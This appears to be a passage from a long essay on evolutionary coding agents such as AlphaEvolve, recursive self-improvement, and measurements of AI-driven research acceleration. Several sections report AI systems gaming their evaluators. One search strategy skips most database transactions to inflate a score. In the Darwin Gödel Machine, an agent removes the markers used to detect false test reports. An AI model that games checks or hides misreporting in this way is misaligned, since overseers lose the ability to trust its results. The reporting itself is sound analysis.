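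Reading only part of a model's internal workings can still reveal things that ordinary tests miss. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had undergone further training. They also examined methods meant to make a model forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. The models answered fewer questions correctly afterwards, but most of the methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge instead of removing it.

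## How does software write better software?

A search over ordinary computer programs produces code that a programmer can read and often use straight away, whereas training a neural network produces billions of numbers that people struggle to interpret.

Engineers have wanted computers to write programs since the 1950s, when "automatic programming" mostly meant what is now called compiling. IBM's Fortran compiler of 1957 translated formulas into machine instructions, but a person still had to work out the formulas. From the late 1960s, researchers tried to derive programs by logic. The user stated exactly what the output should be for every input, the computer proved that such an output always exists, and the steps of the proof became the program. For anything complicated, writing the exact statement was about as hard as writing the program. Other systems inferred programs from examples.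 Excel has included one since 2013 that can extract surnames from a column of full names after one or two examples. John Koza's genetic programming needed only a score for how well each program worked, but it altered code at random, so most changes made the programs worse.

Language models have been trained on enough code to make more sensible changes. In an evolutionary coding agent, a language model rewrites programs and a search procedure keeps the ones that an evaluator scores well.

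### The loop

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a system Google DeepMind built to find new mathematical objects and algorithms. FunSearch keeps an archive of working programs and their scores. At each step it picks two programs, preferring high scores and short code. It puts them in a prompt, with the lower-scoring one first, and adds the opening line of a third version. A language model completes the third version, and an evaluator runs it. FunSearch discards the new program if it crashes, takes too long or produces something invalid, and otherwise adds it to the archive.

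The language model replaces both mutation and crossover. It can take an idea from one parent and build it into the other, whereas Koza's method could only swap branches. FunSearch also splits the archive into "islands" that evolve separately, so that an early success can't crowd out every other approach. It periodically erases the worse half of the islands and restarts each one from a copy of a good program on a surviving island.

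FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which can be illustrated with the card game Set. The game's 81 cards vary in four features, each with three values, and players look for three cards that, in each feature, are either all alike or all different. A cap set is a collection of cards with no such trio. With four features, the largest cap set has 20 cards. With eight features, nobody knows the maximum, but FunSearch found a cap set of 512 when the record was 496. Its experiments used about a million programs from the language model.

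People wrote most of the winning program, the part that repeatedly added the highest-priority card that didn't complete a trio. Only the function that set the priorities evolved. Because that function was readable, the researchers could learn from it. On a related problem, they noticed that the evolved function treated certain groups of features alike, and they used this symmetry to improve on the search's result.

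AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is a larger version of the same idea. According to *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the system can rewrite hundreds of lines of code, compared with 10 to 20 for FunSearch, and needs thousands of model calls instead of millions. The user marks which parts of the code may change, and language models propose edits, each pairing a piece of existing code with its replacement. A fast model supplies most of the ideas, and a stronger one occasionally supplies better ones. The system runs new programs on easy tests first, so that bad ones waste little computation.

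### Twenty-six circles

One of AlphaEvolve's test problems is to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. The evaluator receives 78 numbers, the centre (xᵢ, yᵢ) and radius rᵢ of each circle. It checks that every circle is inside the square and that no two overlap:

rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ and rᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ for each circle

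(xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)² for each of the 325 pairs

If the arrangement passes, its score is the sum of the radii.

A crude starting program might put 25 circles of radius 0.1 in a five-by-five grid and fit the last into a gap between four of them, where its radius can be at most about 0.041, for a score of 2.541. The language model receives the code and the score, and might propose staggered rows instead of a grid. Another edit might add a routine that nudges the centres and recalculates the largest radii that fit. This calculation is easy because, once the centres are fixed, the overlap rule only limits the sum rᵢ + rⱼ for each pair. Later prompts include the edits that raise the score, so the model can build on them.

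In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) usually evolved programs that search for a good arrangement. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best arrangement so far. One slow call to a language model can lead to millions of fast trials. Programs that search broadly tend to do well at first, and those that make fine adjustments tend to do better near the end.

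AlphaEvolve reached 2.63586, slightly above the previous record of about 2.634. Several later systems have reached 2.63598, better by about one part in 20,000. The problem may not need a language model. Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, report improved solutions to problems of this type from general-purpose optimisation software, although some of them work for a company that sells the software.

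### What AlphaEvolve has found

AlphaEvolve's most famous result concerns matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the computation in neural networks. The textbook way to multiply two 2 × 2 tables of numbers takes eight multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4 × 4 table is a 2 × 2 table whose entries are themselves 2 × 2 tables, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. For 56 years, nobody found a method for complex numbers that needed fewer and could also be nested in this way, until AlphaEvolve found one with 48.

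AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication method by starting with a bare program that searches for such methods by gradient descent, then improving the program's optimiser, starting values and measure of error. Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that these changes took 15 successive mutations. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, nesting the new method six deep would use about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's, ignoring additions. The following month, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, removed the need for complex numbers. A method with 47 was known only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0, and Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists finding a method with 47 or fewer for complex numbers as an open problem.

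Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. At Google, it found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. It also slightly shortened the training of the models it runs on.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed uses well beyond mathematics:

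- Changes to a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors cut mistakes in detecting genetic variants by 30%.
- A neural network for planning the flow of power through electricity grids went from finding workable plans in 14% of cases to over 88%.
- New circuits for molecular simulations on Google's Willow quantum processor had a tenth of the error of earlier ones.
- The logistics company FM Logistic improved its routes by 10.4%, saving more than 15,000 kilometres a year.

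A company chose these examples to promote its product, so they don't show how often AlphaEvolve fails. Georgiev and colleagues give a better idea of that because they report all 67 problems they tried. They found that AlphaEvolve is good at finding results that were already within reach but that nobody had spent the time to find, and that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. Still, the method clearly works in more than one subject. Like AlphaZero, it starts again for each new task and produces a program for that task.

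### Which part does the work?

The archive and the selection rules, which are the evolutionary part, may account for some of these results. The language model and the people who set up the problem would account for the rest.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested this on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Since AlphaEvolve's code is not public, they used ShinkaEvolve, an open system from the Japanese company Sakana AI. Its refinements, described in the paper *ShinkaEvolve*, include rejecting programs too similar to earlier ones and learning which language model to call. Gideoni and colleagues compared it with two much simpler methods. Plain sampling repeatedly asks a language model for a program and keeps the best. Sequential sampling also shows the model a few earlier programs, chosen at random from those that ran successfully,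 regardless of score. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem.

Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and plain sampling did so on four. Four of the problems show how varied the results were:

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Plain sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
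| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Sakana AI employs one of the three researchers, so they had no obvious motive to make ShinkaEvolve look bad. But the researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, and a second run might have changed some results. A tie may mean that every method reached the best answer available, in which case the problem can't show which method is better. Results differ widely on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch another one of the same size. AlphaEvolve's lead there could come from its search, but it probably also had a larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts.

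The most striking result came from the uncertainty inequality, a problem about functions and their Fourier transforms. All the methods had lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, and ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods lowered the bound to 0.3482. Restating the problem therefore improved the bound about twenty times as much as searching the original version had.

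Hints have a similar effect. ShinkaEvolve found its best circle packing in all three runs when the prompt included an expert's advice, but in only one of three without it. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to make a type of geometric set as small as possible. Without hints, it missed the best known size. After they told it what size was possible, but not how to reach it, it found several constructions of that size.

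Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 search runs by four systems with five language models, each run lasting 100 steps. About 30% of the lines of code that the models added were exact copies of lines that earlier edits had deleted from the same program's ancestors. Some of this is reasonable, since undoing a bad change is often right, but the share of restored lines kept growing in almost every run.

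The most common type of edit adjusted the constants in a program, such as a step size or a number of repetitions. Edits that added an outside library, made the code faster or changed its basic structure were rarer but more likely to raise the score. Pelleriti and colleagues then took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and used a standard tuning method to adjust their constants, with only 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best one from the whole run. This suggests that the later steps mostly tuned constants, and did so inefficiently. The earlier steps may still have mattered, because they produced a program worth tuning.

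CodeEvolve, another open system, provides the best evidence for the other side. In *CODEEVOLVE*, Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) compared the full system with a simpler evolutionary loop and with a version that sent the model the same prompt every time. The full system did best on every problem they tried. It was the only version to beat AlphaEvolve at packing 32 circles. With 26 circles, the simpler loop needed more than twice as many evaluations to catch up with the full system. Without the extra programs that CodeEvolve shows the model for inspiration, the system did not reach AlphaEvolve's 32-circle score.

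These findings conflict less than they seem to. In both comparisons, a model generally did better when it could see earlier programs, so the disagreement is about how much careful selection adds to that benefit. Assumpção and colleagues tested a fairly small open model, while the simple methods of Gideoni and colleagues used Google's much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. A weaker model may need more help from the search. Georgiev and colleagues found something similar when they ran AlphaEvolve with a cheap model. On an easy problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, and on a hard problem it never found the most elaborate constructions. I suspect selection matters less as models improve, but nobody has tested this by running the same comparison on a wide range of models.

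### The scheduler that skipped the work

The ranking of these systems depends on how many times people run them. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three search strategies 40 times each on five tasks. On a task about sending data cheaply between data centres, EvoX ranked last on a typical single run but first on the best of its 40 runs. Most published comparisons use one to three runs.

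Another task was to order 100 database transactions so that the last one finishes as early as possible. The score was

1,000,000 / (1 + total time), with the time added up over three such workloads.

The best program from a strategy called AdaEvolve had a total time of 46 and scored 21,277, more than four times any earlier result. It ran one transaction in each workload and ignored the other 99. The evaluator checked that the list of transactions was consistent but not that it was complete. AdaEvolve found this loophole in two of its 40 runs. The best program from the second-placed strategy, OpenEvolve, left out about 45 of the 300 transactions. EvoX came last, with a score of 4,386, but its best program was the only one of the three that ran all 300 transactions.

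A person reading the code would spot this trick quickly, whereas cheating learned by a neural network is harder to detect. But someone has to read the code, and people are less likely to suspect a score slightly above the record than one four times as high.

### Letting the model run the search

In the systems described so far, people set the rules in advance for choosing which earlier programs the model sees. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) lets the model choose. The model works as a coding agent that can look up any earlier attempt in a database, write its own tools, run experiments and decide when to submit a program for scoring. When it gets stuck, it records what it has learned and stops, and a new session starts with the same database but no memory of the earlier reasoning. After a long stall, these restarts made an improvement more likely.

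AgentDiscover matched or beat every rival on eleven standard tasks when all used the same language model, and it tied for first on the 26-circle problem. On a test of writing fast code for a simulated processor, it cut the running time to 1,016 cycles for $25, while the best rival reached 1,098 for $118. Its programs would also have won seven past programming contests against the original human competitors. Each figure comes from a single run, so the narrow wins are weak evidence, but the processor result is hard to attribute to luck. Farahbakhsh and colleagues also cite a test of 30 fixed search strategies in which none reliably beat a simple baseline.

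Part of the benefit seems to come from experimenting. In *AgenticEvolve*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) let agents write and run their own tests between official evaluations, then removed only that ability. With all three language models they tried, the agents that could experiment produced better programs for packing items into bins and scheduling factory jobs. If this trend continues, a genetic algorithm may become just one of the tools a language model can choose, and the model will be what carries over from one problem to the next.

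### Who writes the evaluator?

All of these systems need a person to choose the problem and supply an evaluator. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that require experiments by hand, because the search has to score thousands of candidates automatically. Reports differ on how much work the set-up takes. Georgiev and colleagues say that preparing a problem usually took up to a few hours, whereas *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months working out the constraints and scoring that would lead it to valid solutions. These accounts could both be true, since many scientific problems lack the kind of obvious score that circle packing has.

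An evaluator also has to reward partial progress. In one problem, Georgiev and colleagues looked for a way to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. Counting the pairs that touch would give no credit for near misses, so they scored the distances between cylinders instead, and the search went faster and got better results. Thompson also had to find a way to reward partial progress before his chip could evolve.

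Evaluators can also have loopholes. If a function must be positive everywhere but the evaluator checks it only at certain points, a program can let it go negative in between. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit such gaps. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that several evaluators they had taken from earlier work were faulty. On a signal-processing task, AgentDiscover scored 0.926 with the original evaluator and 0.795 with the corrected one.

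A language model can do some of the work of judging programs. AlphaEvolve lets users add a model's assessment of qualities that are hard to define in code, such as simplicity. However, the weaknesses that AlphaEvolve exploited included unreliable answers from cheap models. A language model could also write the whole evaluator, but a search for better evaluators would need some way to score them. Scoring evaluators by how well programs do on them would favour one that gives every program full marks.

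## Can software that writes software improve itself into general intelligence?

AlphaEvolve has improved some of the code that trains the language models it runs on. If better models make AlphaEvolve better at improving that code, the gains could build on each other. People call this recursive self-improvement, and some expect it to take AI far past human ability within a few years.

I. J. Good made the best-known argument for this in 1965. It goes roughly like this:

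1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass every intellectual activity of any person.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design still better ones, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave people far behind.

The first three steps are hard to fault because they follow almost directly from the definition. But a machine that surpasses people at everything is already general, so Good's argument describes what happens after general intelligence arrives. Applying it to today's software would require starting with a machine that is good only at AI research, then explaining why its successors would become good at everything else. Step 4 also doesn't follow from step 3, because each machine might improve on the last by less and less.

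### When does improvement accelerate?

Improvement accelerates only if each round speeds up research by more than the remaining problems get harder. Suppose each round doubles the speed at which an AI does research, and the first round takes 12 months. The easy improvements come first, so every round needs d times as much work as the one before. Then

length of round n = 12 × (d/2)^(n−1) months.

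| d | Length of the tenth round | Time for all ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.6 months | 4.5 years |
| 2.0 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 2.5 | 7.5 years | 33 years |

Ten rounds make the AI about a thousand times faster in each case. Improvement gradually slows toward a halt if d is above 2. If d is below 2, the rounds keep getting shorter, and at 1.6 infinitely many of them would fit into five years. That can't happen, so some limit outside the model would have to slow the improvement.

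The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, doubts that growth of this kind would last long enough to matter. He cites a model by Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. He compares such models to a famous 1960 extrapolation of world population growth, in which the population became infinite by 2026.

One of Thorstad's main objections is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced less than one. Research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving only because companies put far more money and labour into the research.

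By these figures, d is above 1, but improvement fizzles only if d is above 2. Chips doubled in capacity about every two years, or roughly 21 times over that period. An 18-fold decline therefore means each doubling took only about 15% more work than the last, which makes d about 1.15. If chips had designed their own successors, and twice the capacity had meant twice the research speed, progress would have accelerated greatly.

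The second condition is doubtful, however. Thorstad points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. David Chalmers assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that a fairly small difference between Alan Turing and an average person led to the computer. Thorstad fairly replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made.

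Bottlenecks are a more serious problem for the model. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest at all, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Suppose d is 1.6, but a tenth of the work in each round always goes at its original speed. The rounds then take 12, 10.6, 10.0, 10.4, 12.3 and 16.1 months, so they stop getting shorter after the third. A machine that could do most AI research, but not all of it, would speed up progress only temporarily. This may be why Good's argument needs a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity.

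### Programs that edit themselves

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a design for a self-improving program called the Gödel machine. It works on its task while searching for proofs about its own code, and it rewrites part of itself only after proving that doing so now will bring more reward than continuing to search. It can rewrite its proof searcher under the same rule, and so improve the way it improves itself. Nobody has built a full version, because it is extremely hard to prove that a change to a complicated program will pay off when the program's model of the world is incomplete.

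More recent systems test their changes instead of proving that they will help. STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues described in 2023, begins with a short program that prompts a language model for better versions of some code and keeps the best. STOP then gives this improver its own code to improve, and scores each new version by how well it improves other programs. With GPT-4, later versions were better, and some used genetic algorithms the model suggested. With the weaker GPT-3.5, they got worse on average. A self-editing program therefore seems to need a fairly capable model to improve itself.

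The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), by Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues, edits a coding agent made up of a language model and a harness, the software that supplies the model's inputs, memory and tools. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, shows it a record of its failures and has it change its own harness. It then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it had risen from 14.2% to 30.7%.

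The agents had given themselves better tools for editing files, for example, and had learned to write several solutions and choose among them. Some of these changes also helped when the researchers swapped in a different language model. But the system never changed the weights of its language model, the rules of the archive or the tests. When the researchers asked it to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had run tests, one agent instead removed the markers that the evaluator used to detect false reports.

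*Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that can edit more of itself. While working on a problem, the agent revises its search rules, memory, tools and instructions, including the procedures it uses to decide on revisions. If it keeps developing one early success with little improvement, it can write a tool that displays where its effort has gone, then change how it chooses which programs to develop. It beat EvoX by an average of 20.5% on ten programming-contest tasks. However, the evaluator and the number of attempts stay fixed, and Organon can't edit the language model.

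These results show that software can improve a harness, which can matter a great deal. But a harness can only draw out abilities the model already has. For the loop to continue, AI would also have to help make better models.

### What a faster kernel is worth

AlphaEvolve gives a real example of AI speeding up the training of a model. It found a better way to split up large matrix multiplications in a kernel, a small piece of code that runs constantly during training. Novikov and colleagues report that this made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. If the kernel took a fraction f of the training time, the saving was

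f × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.187f.

Setting this equal to 0.01 gives f ≈ 0.053, so the kernel took about 5% of the training time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have shortened training by only about 5%. Halving the training time would take about 69 successive improvements of 1% each.

The effect on the next AlphaEvolve is smaller still. If engineers spent the saved 1% on a slightly larger model and slightly more text, the loss for a model of Chinchilla's size would fall from 1.9739 to 1.9736, according to the corrected scaling law. A better reason to expect a feedback loop is that AlphaEvolve cut kernel optimisation from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. Engineers can use the time they save to look for larger improvements.

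Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, has compared what such improvements cost when made by people and by AI agents. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that people spent about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% gain. At that rate, $10,000 would buy a gain of about 4%.

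METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, were noise. The comparison may be unfair to the models, because they started from a record that people had already improved dozens of times. It also predates the strongest models of late 2026. But the gap between the older and newer models suggests that AI had only recently become able to make any progress on this problem.

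### How long a task can AI finish?

METR is best known for measuring AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. The tasks are mostly in software. METR times skilled people on them, then fits a curve to each model's results:

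chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and β is 1, the model should succeed at 80% of four-hour tasks.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's time horizons as 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The horizon therefore doubled about every 6.3 months between the first two models and every 3.4 months between the last two. That looks like acceleration, but the estimate for Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had too few tasks that the model couldn't do.

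The general trend is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by at most 10%, though the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal proportional increases in the time horizon also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and found that those taking humans 30 minutes were little harder for AI than those taking 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If anything, this makes the progress since o1 more impressive.

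Critics mostly object to what people infer from the trend. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the tasks only involve software. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. Programs score the tasks automatically, mistakes usually have minor consequences, and none of the tasks requires working with anyone else. Witkin also considers the sample of people too small and biased. Witkin's conclusion seems too strong, since a model that finishes day-long programming tasks is clearly more useful than one that can't, but the tasks do differ from ordinary work.

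Data from inside AI companies give much shorter time horizons than benchmarks do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks set by its own staff. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Applying METR's curve to the October figures gives a 50% horizon, the length of task that agents complete half the time, of a little over two hours, and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also arrives at 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for badly specified tasks, and about nine for Google. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives figures 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

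Length may not be the main reason these tasks are hard. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. The company also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved, so greater ability may not explain all of the rise since March.

In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.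 The failure at designing evaluations is particularly relevant to self-improvement, because a system that can't write good evaluators still needs people to decide what counts as an improvement.

### Does AI make researchers faster?

AI could also speed up its own development by helping the people who work on it. In early 2025, METR tested whether AI made experienced programmers faster by randomly allowing or forbidding it on tasks they had chosen from their own open-source projects. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, yet the programmers believed it had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own productivity.

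METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. AI now seemed to cut the time by 18% for the original group and by 4% for the newcomers, but both margins of error included no effect. The true benefit was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR concluded that the data were unreliable and began redesigning the study.

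Anthropic's own code suggests a bigger effect. AI already wrote most of it by late 2025 and writes nearly all of it now, according to a later note by Kwa (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research, because researchers also have to think, plan experiments and interpret results. Kwa uses a standard formula from economics:

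research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

If coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, β is 0.5, and eight times the code gives 8^0.5 = 2.83 times the output. This assumes that AI helps only with code. Kwa finds that the result barely changes under different assumptions about how well code can substitute for other work, but it depends on how much the code is worth. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote perhaps 1.83 times as many lines per task with AI. If Anthropic's code is padded to the same degree, output has only about doubled. Researchers may also be writing programs that are barely worth having because they have become so easy to write. Kwa's best guess is 2.5 times the output, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the modelling.

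Faster researchers still have to share a limited supply of computing power. Kwa cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that overall research speed is proportional to researchers' output raised to the power 0.55. A 2.83-fold gain in output would then speed up research by a factor of 2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.77, and doubling the speed would take about a 3.5-fold gain.

### Anthropic's faster year

METR tried to measure the overall effect directly by spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*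 (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which would mean that AI alone sped up progress by a factor of about 1.8.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models, including three it had not released, have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this. Anthropic staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated those informal polls as very weak evidence, and its first trial with programmers supports that view.

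There are good reasons to be cautious about the doubling. METR itself says that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the faster pace. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

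OpenAI's figures show a smaller change. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the company's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the index. That is only about 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for leading models since late 2024, although the periods and methods differ. OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily, running an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per person per day in October. If AI's effect on research were as large as METR estimates, one might expect to see it more clearly at OpenAI.

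Still, Anthropic's doubling surprised some well-informed people. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has set a threshold for stronger security and monitoring, the point at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August, Anthropic believed it had not reached that threshold, but METR's findings put it there or very near.

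In the numerical model, a faster pace means shorter rounds, which a d below 2 would produce. But the model changes only the AI, while Anthropic's other inputs were growing too. The first rounds with a bottleneck would also look like a single doubling. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion.

The most likely bottleneck is judgement about which ideas to pursue. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every core idea they named behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026). One said their own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring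 still credited people with all the ideas they named. A few interviews covering two months are too little evidence to establish a trend, but one researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the forecasts of 2026

In 2008, Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over whether such a loop could run away, in an exchange collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which would use its tools to improve its tools until it could dominate most industries. The nearest real example was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help build better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools had not made it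 radically productive, even at improving those tools.

Hanson's explanation was that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky put more weight on "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next effort. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. A mouse could help Engelbart's team work without helping them design the next mouse.

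Events have supported parts of both positions. A language model can help design its successor, and AI appears to have sped up Anthropic's research substantially, which Engelbart's tools never did for his team. But these gains have come inside large companies whose staff still supply most of the important ideas. This is closer to Hanson's picture than to a small group or a single program improving itself in isolation.

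OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Agents still rarely did high-level planning, and OpenAI says it doesn't know how to achieve full recursive self-improvement safely.

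In November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel had thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. That progress is a reasonable guide to the parts of AI research that a program can score, such as making training faster. It is a weaker guide to designing evaluations or choosing a research direction. If those tasks stay slow, they could end the acceleration even if they make up only a tenth of the work.

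Ege Erdil, one of the researchers who corrected the Chinchilla scaling law, expects a longer wait. In a debate Patel published two weeks later, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040.

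## How general are the strongest systems of 2026?

Patel and Erdil were forecasting systems that nobody has built yet. Researchers can more easily find out how general existing systems are by testing them on unfamiliar tasks, such as Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles. In September 2026, Astra scored 99.9% or 62.7% on the newest of the three ARC-AGI tests, depending on the software around it.

### A puzzle about falling

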